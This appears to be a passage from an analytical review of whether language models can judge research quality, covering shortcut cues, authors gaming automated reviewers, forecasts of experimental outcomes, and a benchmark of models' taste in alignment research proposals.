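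In a more extreme test, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had language models rate 120 fake economics papers, which were also written by language models and had no real research behind them. GPT-4o mini rated the fakes about half a point higher on a six-point scale than papers from the 25 top-ranked journals in the sample, after adjusting for length and field. This result depends heavily on the length adjustment, because the fakes averaged 1,427 words and a typical paper in the collection had more than 12,000. Most of the other models rated the fakes about as low as papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals, or slightly lower.

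All of these experiments tested general-purpose models that were given a prompt. A judge trained on citations or acceptance decisions could be either more or less sensitive to wording than these models, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on held-out papers.

### What each test can exclude

Developers have used several other tests to argue that their judges learned more than shortcuts. Each test rules out some explanations for a high score but not others.

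| Test | Shortcuts that a pass makes less likely | Shortcuts that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers | Memorized outcomes, cues that have stopped working | Any cue that still works |
| Other fields | One field's jargon or favorite topics | Cues that fields share, such as confident claims |
| Other metrics | Quirks of a single label | Anything that raises both metrics |
| Matched authors | Recognizing a famous person or laboratory | Topic, method and wording |
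| Matched topics | A preference for whole subjects | Fashionable methods, wording, signs of a famous laboratory |
| Shortened text | Cues in the deleted passages | Topic and anything else the summary keeps |
| Paraphrase | Exact phrases and sentence structure | Topic, and claims that survive rewording |
| Outcomes that no reader's opinion influences | Features that work only by impressing readers | Features that go along with success, such as a method's age |

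Tong and colleagues' citation judges passed the first five tests to varying degrees. The shortened pitches that Gong and colleagues used still revealed the topic. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) applied the last two tests in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They trained small models to predict which of two ideas had scored higher on a benchmark, a standard test of how well a method performs. Rewording the winning idea in each pair barely changed the models' accuracy.

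Labels based on benchmark scores exclude fame and fashion as direct causes, because readers' admiration can't raise a score. But on the pairs with the widest performance gaps, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea had won. Newer methods usually beat older ones, so a judge can score well by guessing which idea is newer. One model sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even when neither description gave a date.

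### How a detector of fashion passes

Passing several tests is less reassuring when one shortcut can pass them all. The judge in the earlier example always picks the paper on the more fashionable topic, although fashion is unrelated to merit. Even if it only guesses when the two topics are equally fashionable, it could pass tests based on citations, reviewers' excitement, and discussion by journalists and social media users, provided that fashion raises all three.

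Each test has 1,000 pairs, of which 600 pair a fashionable paper with an unfashionable one. If the fashionable paper has more citations in 90% of those 600, the judge gets 540 right by picking it, plus about 200 of the other 400 by guessing, for an accuracy of about 74%.

| Test | Mixed pairs in which the label favors the fashionable paper | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same years as training | 90% | 74% |
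| Citations, following year | 85% | 71% |
| Review scores | 75% | 65% |
| Online attention | 85% | 71% |
| Citations, matched topics | No mixed pairs | 50% |
| Merit | 50% | 50% |

A judge that tracks fashionable topics rather than merit could still generalize to the following year's papers and to two metrics it never saw in training. Fashions usually last longer than a year, and they influence all the metrics, so the other two aren't independent evidence. Only the test on matched topics would show that the judge doesn't track merit.

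Promotional language may be a surface feature that lets a judge predict outcomes without assessing merit. It is associated with funding, and *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* links it to citations and public attention as well. A judge that had learned only to detect promotional words could therefore predict all three better than chance.

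The judges that Tong and colleagues trained can't be pure detectors of fashionable topics, because training still improved their accuracy on matched topics.

### When a surface feature is good evidence

A defender of learned judges could reply that some of these features are real signs of quality. An author who understands her result can usually explain it clearly, and mistakes are easier to find in a clear paper. Li and colleagues accept that clarity legitimately matters in a review. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* reports that promotional words correlate with novelty and later citations, and suggests that they mainly reflect how innovative the proposal is.

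Howell and colleagues reject this defense for prestige, arguing that the university's name carried no information about the work because the text was identical in every version of a paper. That is true of their ten papers, but a judge sees only one version, and the name may be weak evidence of something the text can't show, such as whether the laboratory collected its data carefully. The name changed the score in the audit, but testing whether it also made the score less accurate would require comparing judges with and without names on papers whose quality is known from another source. Even if names improved accuracy on average, a judge that used them would be unfair to a good paper from a little-known university.

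The defender could add that a judge can be useful without knowing causes, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Konan and colleagues can't say why PaperScorer prefers one paper to another, but its scores predicted the later citations of ICLR 2025 papers about as well as human review scores did, with a correlation of about 0.25 for each. When they gave its estimate to a Claude agent reviewing papers, the agent's accuracy at predicting decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. Adding the score to a literature search made the search 8.7% better at putting the right papers in the top ten results.

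These are real benefits, although Konan and colleagues call the citation result preliminary because it comes from a small sample of one year's papers. Citations and acceptance both depend on what readers think, so they could agree partly because readers rely on the same surface features in both cases.

The barometer argument works when new papers come from the same kinds of authors, writing as before, and an occasional mistake does little harm, as in sorting a reading list. It works less well for finding exceptional research, which may not resemble earlier successes. It also assumes that judging papers by a feature doesn't change which papers have it, just as reading a barometer doesn't change the weather. But authors can change their papers to suit a judge.

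### Once authors respond to the judge

Suppose 30 of 100 papers are strong, and 24 of the strong papers and 21 of the 70 weak ones have an attractive figure on the first page. A judge that accepts every paper with such a figure accepts 45, of which 24, or 53%, are strong, compared with 30% if it picked at random. Then a new tool lets almost anyone make such a figure, and 29 of the strong papers and 63 of the weak ones have one. The same judge now accepts 92 papers, and only 32% of them are strong.

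*PaperBanana* (2026) describes an automatic illustrator for research papers. To give it a style guide, the developers had Gemini 3 Pro describe the colors, shapes and typography of figures from NeurIPS 2025 papers while ignoring the science. *APRES* (2026) revises a paper's text in a loop. One model scores the paper and comments on it, another rewrites it, and the next round starts from the best-scoring version. The aim is to make papers clearer, and the score stands in for future impact, which nobody can know yet. But the loop would keep a change that raised the score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, even if it didn't help readers.

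In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting with superficial edits raised a language-model reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers, though some of those papers might have scored higher on a second reading anyway. The results also depend on which model does the rewriting. When Li and colleagues asked for all six kinds of stronger presentation at once, Opus 4.8 raised ratings by 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5 by only 0.03. Repeating the process brought diminishing gains. But an author with access to the judge can try several versions and submit the one that scores best, so she doesn't need a method that works on average.

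Authors may have been adapting to human judges for decades. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* cites studies showing that papers in *Science* have used fewer cautious words over the past 25 years, and that promotional terms became more common in four disciplines between 1965 and 2015. A learned judge could speed up this adaptation, because it scores every paper in seconds and by the same standard. A model trained to raise its scores from the judge, like the idea generator that Tong and colleagues built, can adapt even faster.

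Some features track merit more reliably because they are harder to add to a weak paper than to a strong one. Anyone can add confident wording, but it is difficult to provide code that lets strangers reproduce a result if the result is wrong. Retraining the judge on newer papers also helps, but only after those papers have been labeled, and by then authors may have started exploiting other features. Before releasing a judge, developers can test whether surface changes fool it by having a language model rewrite weak papers to raise their scores, without changing the research, and checking how many then outscore strong papers.

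## Does skill at ranking papers carry over to untried ideas?

Even a judge that nobody could fool with better wording might be a poor guide to what to study next. People who set research priorities choose among proposals, whereas most of the judges described so far learned from finished papers. Gong's pitches left out the results, but each still came from a completed study that a journal had accepted.

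Finished papers are a biased sample of ideas, because researchers seldom write up the ones that fail. Suppose researchers try 100 ambitious ideas and 100 modest ones. Ten of the ambitious ideas work and lead to papers averaging 100 citations, while 60 of the modest ones work and lead to papers averaging 30. A judge trained on these 70 papers will correctly learn that ambitious papers get more citations. But an untried ambitious idea has an expected 10 citations (0.1 × 100) and an untried modest one has 18 (0.6 × 30), so the judge will rank untried ideas in the wrong order. Collecting more papers won't correct this, because the failed ideas still won't be among them.

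A judge can also learn to rely on the results reported in abstracts, which in a proposal are either missing or only a hope.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

The 2024 study in which reviewers rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones evaluated only proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out some of those ideas. Each researcher received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, written by either an expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then rated the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

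| Average rating out of 10 | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

After the experiments, the model ideas lost their lead on every measure. The human ideas were then rated slightly higher, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the model ideas' ratings fell further than the human ideas' ratings. For most measures, an idea's rating before the experiments correlated only weakly with its rating afterwards.

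The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Those who saw only the proposals often assumed the method would succeed, and one made a favorable verdict conditional on the experiments being "successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, took too many resources to run, or lacked a proper comparison. The researchers had also replaced human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the model-generated ideas, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the conclusions.

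The model-generated ideas lost a whole point for novelty after the experiments were run, although running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Disappointing results probably lowered the reviewers' opinion of the rest of the project. If so, a judge trained on novelty ratings of finished work would partly be learning which projects succeeded.

The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so it is weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. Its more lasting finding is that expert ratings of proposals only weakly predict how projects turn out, so those ratings are poor labels for training a judge of proposals.

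### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Experimental results are a better label for this purpose. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on the same benchmarks, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A language model summarized both methods without their results, and the judge had to pick the one that had done better on most of the benchmarks.

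They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search summaries of earlier papers. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The fine-tuned model's order-consistent accuracy was 77.0%. With the same search but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but independent guesses in the two orders would score only 25%. The models without fine-tuning may therefore have had some skill that the scores didn't show because their answers changed with the order of the ideas.

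Taking both methods from one paper reduces the selection effect, because the data then include the losing methods too. But authors rarely publish a new method that loses to an old one, so a judge could do well by spotting which method is newer. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference, and the system only slightly favored longer descriptions.

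They then had a language model suggest other features that the system might be relying on, and kept 289. On average, the system was 81.3% accurate when the winning idea had more of a feature and 68.5% accurate when it had less. The system seems to rely partly on some of these features, particularly complexity and specialization, but if it relied on them alone, it would be far less accurate when the winning idea had less of them.

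For a human comparison with the system, 25 recruited researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 difficult pairs. Five of them judged each pair, always in their own area.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Majority of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |

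The system had to judge each pair correctly with the ideas in either order, while the experts answered once, so the comparison slightly favors the experts. The best experts had a further advantage, because Wen and colleagues picked them using the same 45 pairs. But the system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and its accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts therefore had almost no shared sense of which ideas would work, at least after about nine minutes per pair.

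The test closest to real use involved 35 unpublished ideas from Si's project, about half written by people and the rest by a model. Each idea was paired with the baseline it was meant to beat, leaving 33 pairs after ties were removed. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Mule and colleagues trained small models on benchmark scores on a larger scale, and the models did well. The 11,488 pairs came from public NLP leaderboards. An 8-billion-parameter model reached an order-consistent accuracy of 77.1% on 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The researchers report that the models were robust to changes in the descriptions' length and wording, but most had the bias towards newer ideas described earlier.

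Accuracy fell sharply outside NLP, on tasks such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The better trained models scored 46% to 49% there, about the same as GPT-5. On Wen's test set, which spans several areas of AI, the best version reached 67.5%, well above its untrained score but below the 77.0% of Wen's larger system. The version that did best in both tests was the one that sometimes justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", so a developer who chose among these models by reading their explanations would probably have rejected it.

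### Forecasting new results

In neuroscience, models did better than experts at recognizing real findings. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts published in a journal in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the original. Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% among those with the most relevant expertise. The models didn't explain their choices, because a program picked the version whose wording each model predicted better.

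The models did much worse when they saw only the altered passage, so they must have used the background and methods. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. But Wen and colleagues consider the task easy, and note that even a small model can exceed 80%. One reason may be that authors write a paper's background after they know the result and can emphasize whatever leads up to it, which they can't do in a proposal.

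*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of results that didn't exist when the ideas were written. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and then implemented them. Five current models predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction of change right for 82% of the ideas. Its predicted changes and the actual changes shared about half of their variation (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76% of the ideas, and Kimi K3, the weakest model, for 69%.

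These predictions could already save a good deal of computing. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea, since √0.49 = 0.7. But Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be designed to make the score worse, so a model could often get the direction right by recognizing the intention behind an idea. This would rarely help with real proposals, because researchers nearly always intend an improvement. The models also saw the code for each change, which nobody has when choosing among proposals. Without it, the three strongest models did somewhat worse.

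Records of earlier experiments help predict how new ones will rank. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes a test with over 2,600 records from nine research environments, covering several stages of building and running AI models. It reports that knowledge drawn from such records raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings of new experiments by 0.27. Knowledge from other environments was also useful. A laboratory's own logs have an advantage over the published literature because they can include experiments that failed.

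Predicting results is only part of designing good experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the tested model proposes experiments on a given problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score. The experts weren't allowed to use AI when designing experiments. They were better at telling a real improvement from random variation, and the strongest of them measured that variation at the start. Neither the models nor the experts submitted anything that Jaffe and Sherburn classed as a new invention.

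### Spotting a flawed plan

An experiment can also waste effort because no result would answer its question. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify such experiments in advance. They rebuilt 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions by extracting the hypothesis and experimental plan and removing the results. They labeled each proposal high or low in soundness based on ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, excluding papers with middling scores or much disagreement. Twelve models then classified each proposal, using either a standard prompt or one that told them to assume low soundness unless the plan was clearly strong.

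| Judge and prompt | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Twelve models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound plans. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but it also made the models reject most of the sound plans. Scores in the last column, where guessing gets 50%, hardly changed for most models, so the stricter wording made them approve fewer plans without making them better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, rising from 63% to 69%.

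The labels are only a proxy, because the ICLR reviewers had read whole papers. They may have given a low score to a plan that looked reasonable because of the paper's results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these experts labeled unsound.

In a rough comparison based on the reported rates, the experts agreed with the ICLR labels on about 80% of the 327 proposals, rejecting 92% of the unsound ones and approving 58% of the sound ones, for an average of 75%. On the same proposals and labels, the models averaged 59% with the standard prompt, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. A good deal of what reviewers call soundness can therefore be judged before anyone runs an experiment, and the experts judged it better than the models did. These experts may have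 done better than Wen's, who did no better than chance, because checking whether a plan tests its hypothesis is easier than predicting which method will win.

The models can recognize an obvious flaw. When Ho and colleagues edited 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It has difficulty with subtler problems, which an author is also likely to have missed.

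### Do models choose the problems that researchers choose?

All of these tests give the model the idea or at least the problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models choose both. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these with the papers people published in the same areas in 2026.

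Zhong and colleagues measured the overlap between two documents' references as the number of works both cite divided by the number that either cites. If two papers each cite 30 works and share 10, the overlap is 10/50, or 20%. They matched each document with its closest counterpart in the other set and combined the averages for the two directions. The same method applied to the 2026 papers alone gives 16% to 21%, depending on the area, which they call the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level. For ideas, they compared summaries of each document's problem, motivation, approach and research plan, along with its type of contribution, and the models reached 18% of the human level.

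The models' proposals were much closer to researchers' work in the problems they chose than in their methods. For example, a 2026 paper and two proposals addressed the same delay in running large models, caused by fetching parts of the model that aren't in fast memory. The paper's method and one proposal's involved retraining the model to reuse parts already in fast memory. The other proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need. Proposals often addressed the same problem as a paper but took a different approach. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring the models near the human level.

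However, matching what people publish doesn't show that a model has good taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings of the six models. Vague proposals may be easier to match. The comparison between human and model ideas is also unequal, because the human ideas include only those that somebody finished and wrote up, while the models' proposals weren't filtered this way. The six models didn't include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

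Zhong and colleagues also asked reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 50 for expected success and the papers 71. The gap for presentation was only 4 points. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most weren't overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as the work of AI, so some of the gap in expected success may reflect their opinion of AI.

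Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, set a narrower task. They gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine learning paper, along with two possible next steps. One came from the paper's own list of future work and the other from a similar paper. For a project on searching biomedical papers, for example, the step from the paper's own list was to give the search program tools for following citations, and the other was to let human experts approve the program's decisions.

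Across 80 such pairs, the models chose the authors' next step in both orders between 45.0% and 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for independent guessing. A program that always picked the option most similar to the project's description would have scored 80.0% without judging how interesting either option was, because authors' plans tend to resemble the work they have just done.

Trehan and Chopra warn against treating the authors' choices as correct answers, since the alternative was a real plan from another paper and might be the better one. In 24 of the pairs, at least half of the models preferred the alternative in both orders. This preference may reflect a merit that the authors missed, or a shared bias, for instance towards scaling up a method rather than applying it. When the researchers asked most of the models to predict the authors' choice instead, they still picked the alternative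 73% of the time, so their preference usually matched their prediction of what the authors had chosen.

People didn't reliably agree with the authors either. In a small pilot, ten participants picked the authors' option 61.1% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order. Scored the same way, the models would have gotten between 55% and 76%, although the participants judged only 23 of the 80 pairs.

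### Working and mattering

Si's reviewers who wrote that an idea would be exciting if it succeeded were answering only half of a funder's question. If an idea has a probability p of working, is worth W if it works, and teaches researchers something worth F if it fails, its expected value is

V = pW + (1 − p)F.

Suppose that failures are worth nothing, so an idea's value is its chance of working, p, times what it would be worth if it worked, W. A safe idea with p = 0.8 and W = 10 then has a value of 8, and a bold one with p = 0.2 and W = 100 has a value of 20. If the bold idea's chance of working is really 0.05, its value falls to 5 and the safe idea is the better choice. A judge that only predicts success will prefer the safe idea in both cases, and one that only considers W will prefer the bold idea in both.

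The tests by Wen, Mule and Bansal measure how well a judge can predict whether an idea will work, or at least which of two ideas will work better. Current models do this well enough to be useful, particularly when they can draw on earlier experiments. But the researchers fixed the goal in advance, so a judge could get every pair right without knowing whether the goal was worth pursuing. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise say that *TasteVal* doesn't measure skill at choosing problems.

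Judges trained on citations come closer to estimating W, what a project would be worth if it worked. The selection effect distorts this estimate less because W concerns only successes, and the archive contains mostly successes. Multiplying such a judge's estimate by a separate forecast of success would therefore make more sense than using either alone. The product would still have the faults of citations as a measure of importance, and it would be least reliable for ideas unlike anything published.

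Neither kind of judge estimates F. A clear failure can be very valuable if it stops ten other groups from spending a year on the same idea, but published papers contain few examples that a model could learn this from.

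## Can models tell which alignment research proposals are better?

Researchers often can't check an alignment proposal by running an experiment, as they can with a forecast of a benchmark score. A method for catching deceptive models may work on every current model and fail on the later ones it was designed for, which don't exist yet. Developers therefore have to test a model's judgment of alignment proposals by comparing its choices with those of experienced researchers.

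Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% they estimate other researchers would score. The closest earlier work they cite is Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues' (2026) dataset of conceptual arguments rated by experts, which also deals with questions that have no accessible right answer.

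### Writing and rating the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for fellows, who spend four months on a project. The proposals covered ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, to study misalignment by deliberately creating it in a test model, and to supervise models more capable than their supervisors.

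Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated each proposal. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each of the 45 questions in the final set, and several rounds of selection reduced each set of 80 to three. One criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues had found this similarity to be a sign of quality, although selecting for it made the ideas less novel. This left 135 proposals, each under 300 words.

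Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical model's idea, 3 meant something a junior researcher might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher. About half of the scores were 1 or 2, and only 14% were 4 or 5. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

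Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. This avoids a problem seen in the NIH panels, where discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
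|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. This may be partly because the proposals differed little in quality, since the same model had written and helped select all 135 of them. Agreement among grant reviewers similarly seems to vanish when a study includes only strong proposals.

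Discussion raised agreement only among researchers who were strongly confident, and the 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each confident researcher's first score with the partner's. This gave 57%, which they take as a sign that the conversation added something that averaging doesn't. It may have, but with so few comparisons, the 11-point difference could be chance.

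### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
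| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other causes | 19% |

Researchers can quickly clear up a misreading or point out an earlier paper in conversation. They are less likely to settle the first two kinds of disagreement, which make up 44% of the total. In one case, a researcher favored a proposal as a simple first step that the field needed, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other, but neither changed their choice of favorite. A judge trained on both their verdicts would have to learn two different standards or an average that neither researcher holds.

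### Filtering down to 92 pairs

Any two proposals scored by the same researcher could form a pair, even if they answered different questions. Baig and colleagues kept the pairs in which the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They therefore limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which reduced the set to 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

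Each pair's label is one researcher's judgment. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27. So the benchmark largely measures how well a model predicts the taste of two people, although Baig and colleagues checked those labels against other researchers' scores.

That check was indirect, because for many pairs nobody in the other discussion groups had scored both proposals. Instead, they took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and compared the two scores. This comparison matched the label for 77% of pairs, excluding seven ties. They think this slightly understates agreement, since two people may use the five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

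The 77% figure may also be too high. Baig and colleagues justified their filters partly by the agreement they produced in the same ratings, which tends to inflate the estimate. Agreement also falls to about 70% without the four most frequent proposals. If 77% is right, the noise ceiling is roughly 87% by the reasoning used for conference committees, so noise in the labels doesn't explain why models score so low.

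### What 19 models scored

For each pair, a model estimated the probability that the researcher preferred the first proposal. Baig and colleagues averaged the model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the motivating questions, then counted the proposal with the higher probability as the model's choice. The table shows eight of the 19 models.

| Model | Release | Accuracy |
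|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58% |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |

The average for all 19 was 52%. More capable models didn't reliably do better, and Haiku 4.5, the oldest of them, beat Opus 5.

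These scores are very imprecise. If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, because 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/92) = 0.10. Fable 5's score is at the top of that range, and it was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have reached 60% about half the time. Guessing also often produces scores somewhat below 50%, like Gemini's.

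The pairs aren't independent, which widens the margin. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so 40 of a model's 92 answers depend on how it rates those four. In the worst case, a guesser gets all ten pairs with a given proposal right or all ten wrong. The margin is then 1.96 × √(4 × 10² × 0.25 + 52 × 0.25)/92, or about 23 points. The true margin is probably between 10 and 23 points.

The scores are unstable. In a second version of the test, the models gave their own opinion instead of predicting what a particular researcher had preferred. Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, and Haiku 4.5's rose from 56% to 62%. But on the 52 pairs without the four proposals that appeared most often, Haiku scored 53%.

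Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. When Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. Fable 5 was also right on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, and 56% of the 16 where most contradicted it. We would expect this difference if Fable 5 had some sense of what researchers agree on, but 16 pairs are too few to establish it.

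On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and researchers about 70%. That eight-point gap is too small to be sure of with only 52 pairs.

### Do worked examples help?

Baig and colleagues also tested whether models could learn the researchers' taste from examples. They split the 45 questions in three different ways, each time using 30 for teaching and 15 for testing. The prompt included all three proposals for each teaching question, with the researchers' scores, rankings and comments from before and after the discussion. They left out ratings given with weak confidence. Some versions of the prompt also included the written instructions the researchers had followed.

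| Model | Neither | Instructions | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Adding examples to the instructions raised the scores of 12 models and lowered those of six. Kimi K3 reached 66%, the highest score in this experiment, while Opus 5 lost ten points. On average the examples added about three points, a small gain given how imprecise the scores are.

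The models' explanations suggest that they often drew crude rules from the examples. One model described a researcher as a conservative scorer who mostly gave 3s, marked down ideas that relied on synthetic data, and rewarded concrete measurements of security. It then chose between two proposals by sorting them into these types. Baig and colleagues regard this as overfitting, because a judge with general research taste would instead ask whether a project was feasible and would help make advanced AI go well, so they left the examples out of the main test.

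This was somewhat reasonable, since the prompt asked the models to predict how one particular researcher would score the proposals. Knowing that the researcher dislikes synthetic data helps with that prediction, and could even raise the benchmark score because two people supplied 65 of the labels. But a model that learned such a rule could predict the label without having learned the standard behind it.

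These results leave open whether examples can teach taste in alignment research. The models were given about 90 proposals, whereas Gong's models were trained on thousands of pitches and Tong's on 720,341 pairs. The labels were also far noisier. If two researchers agree only 53% of the time, a model needs roughly 17 times as many examples to detect a difference as it would with perfect labels, by the same arithmetic as for conference reviews. Baig and colleagues didn't fine-tune any model on the ratings, and 135 proposals would probably be too few for fine-tuning.

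### Order, questions and novelty

Some models' answers depended heavily on which proposal came first. For Qwen3.7-Max, reversing the order changed the probability by 25 points on average. Much of this was randomness, because asking again in the same order changed it by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. Models that were less sensitive to order tended to score higher (the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy was −0.46), even though the scores average over both orders.

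A larger problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its motivating question. Researchers and models received the same instructions, which said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the ideas themselves. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well each one did so, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

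This hurt their accuracy. With the questions visible, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the questions raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by 17 points on average. It didn't affect their average accuracy on the other pairs, though Fable 5's fell from 69% to 61%.

In one of the discussions, the researcher disliked a proposal because it was "just executing the prompt". This may explain how a model could do worse than chance on such pairs. A model that rates the most literal answer highest will tend to choose the proposals this researcher finds unimaginative.

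The third problem concerns novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (easier for a small team to complete), and which was more novel. They then compared these ratings with each model's own preferences and with those of the researchers. The table shows the correlations, averaged across the five models.

| Model's rating | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
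|---|---|---|
| More important | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| More tractable | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| More novel | −0.02 | 0.40 |

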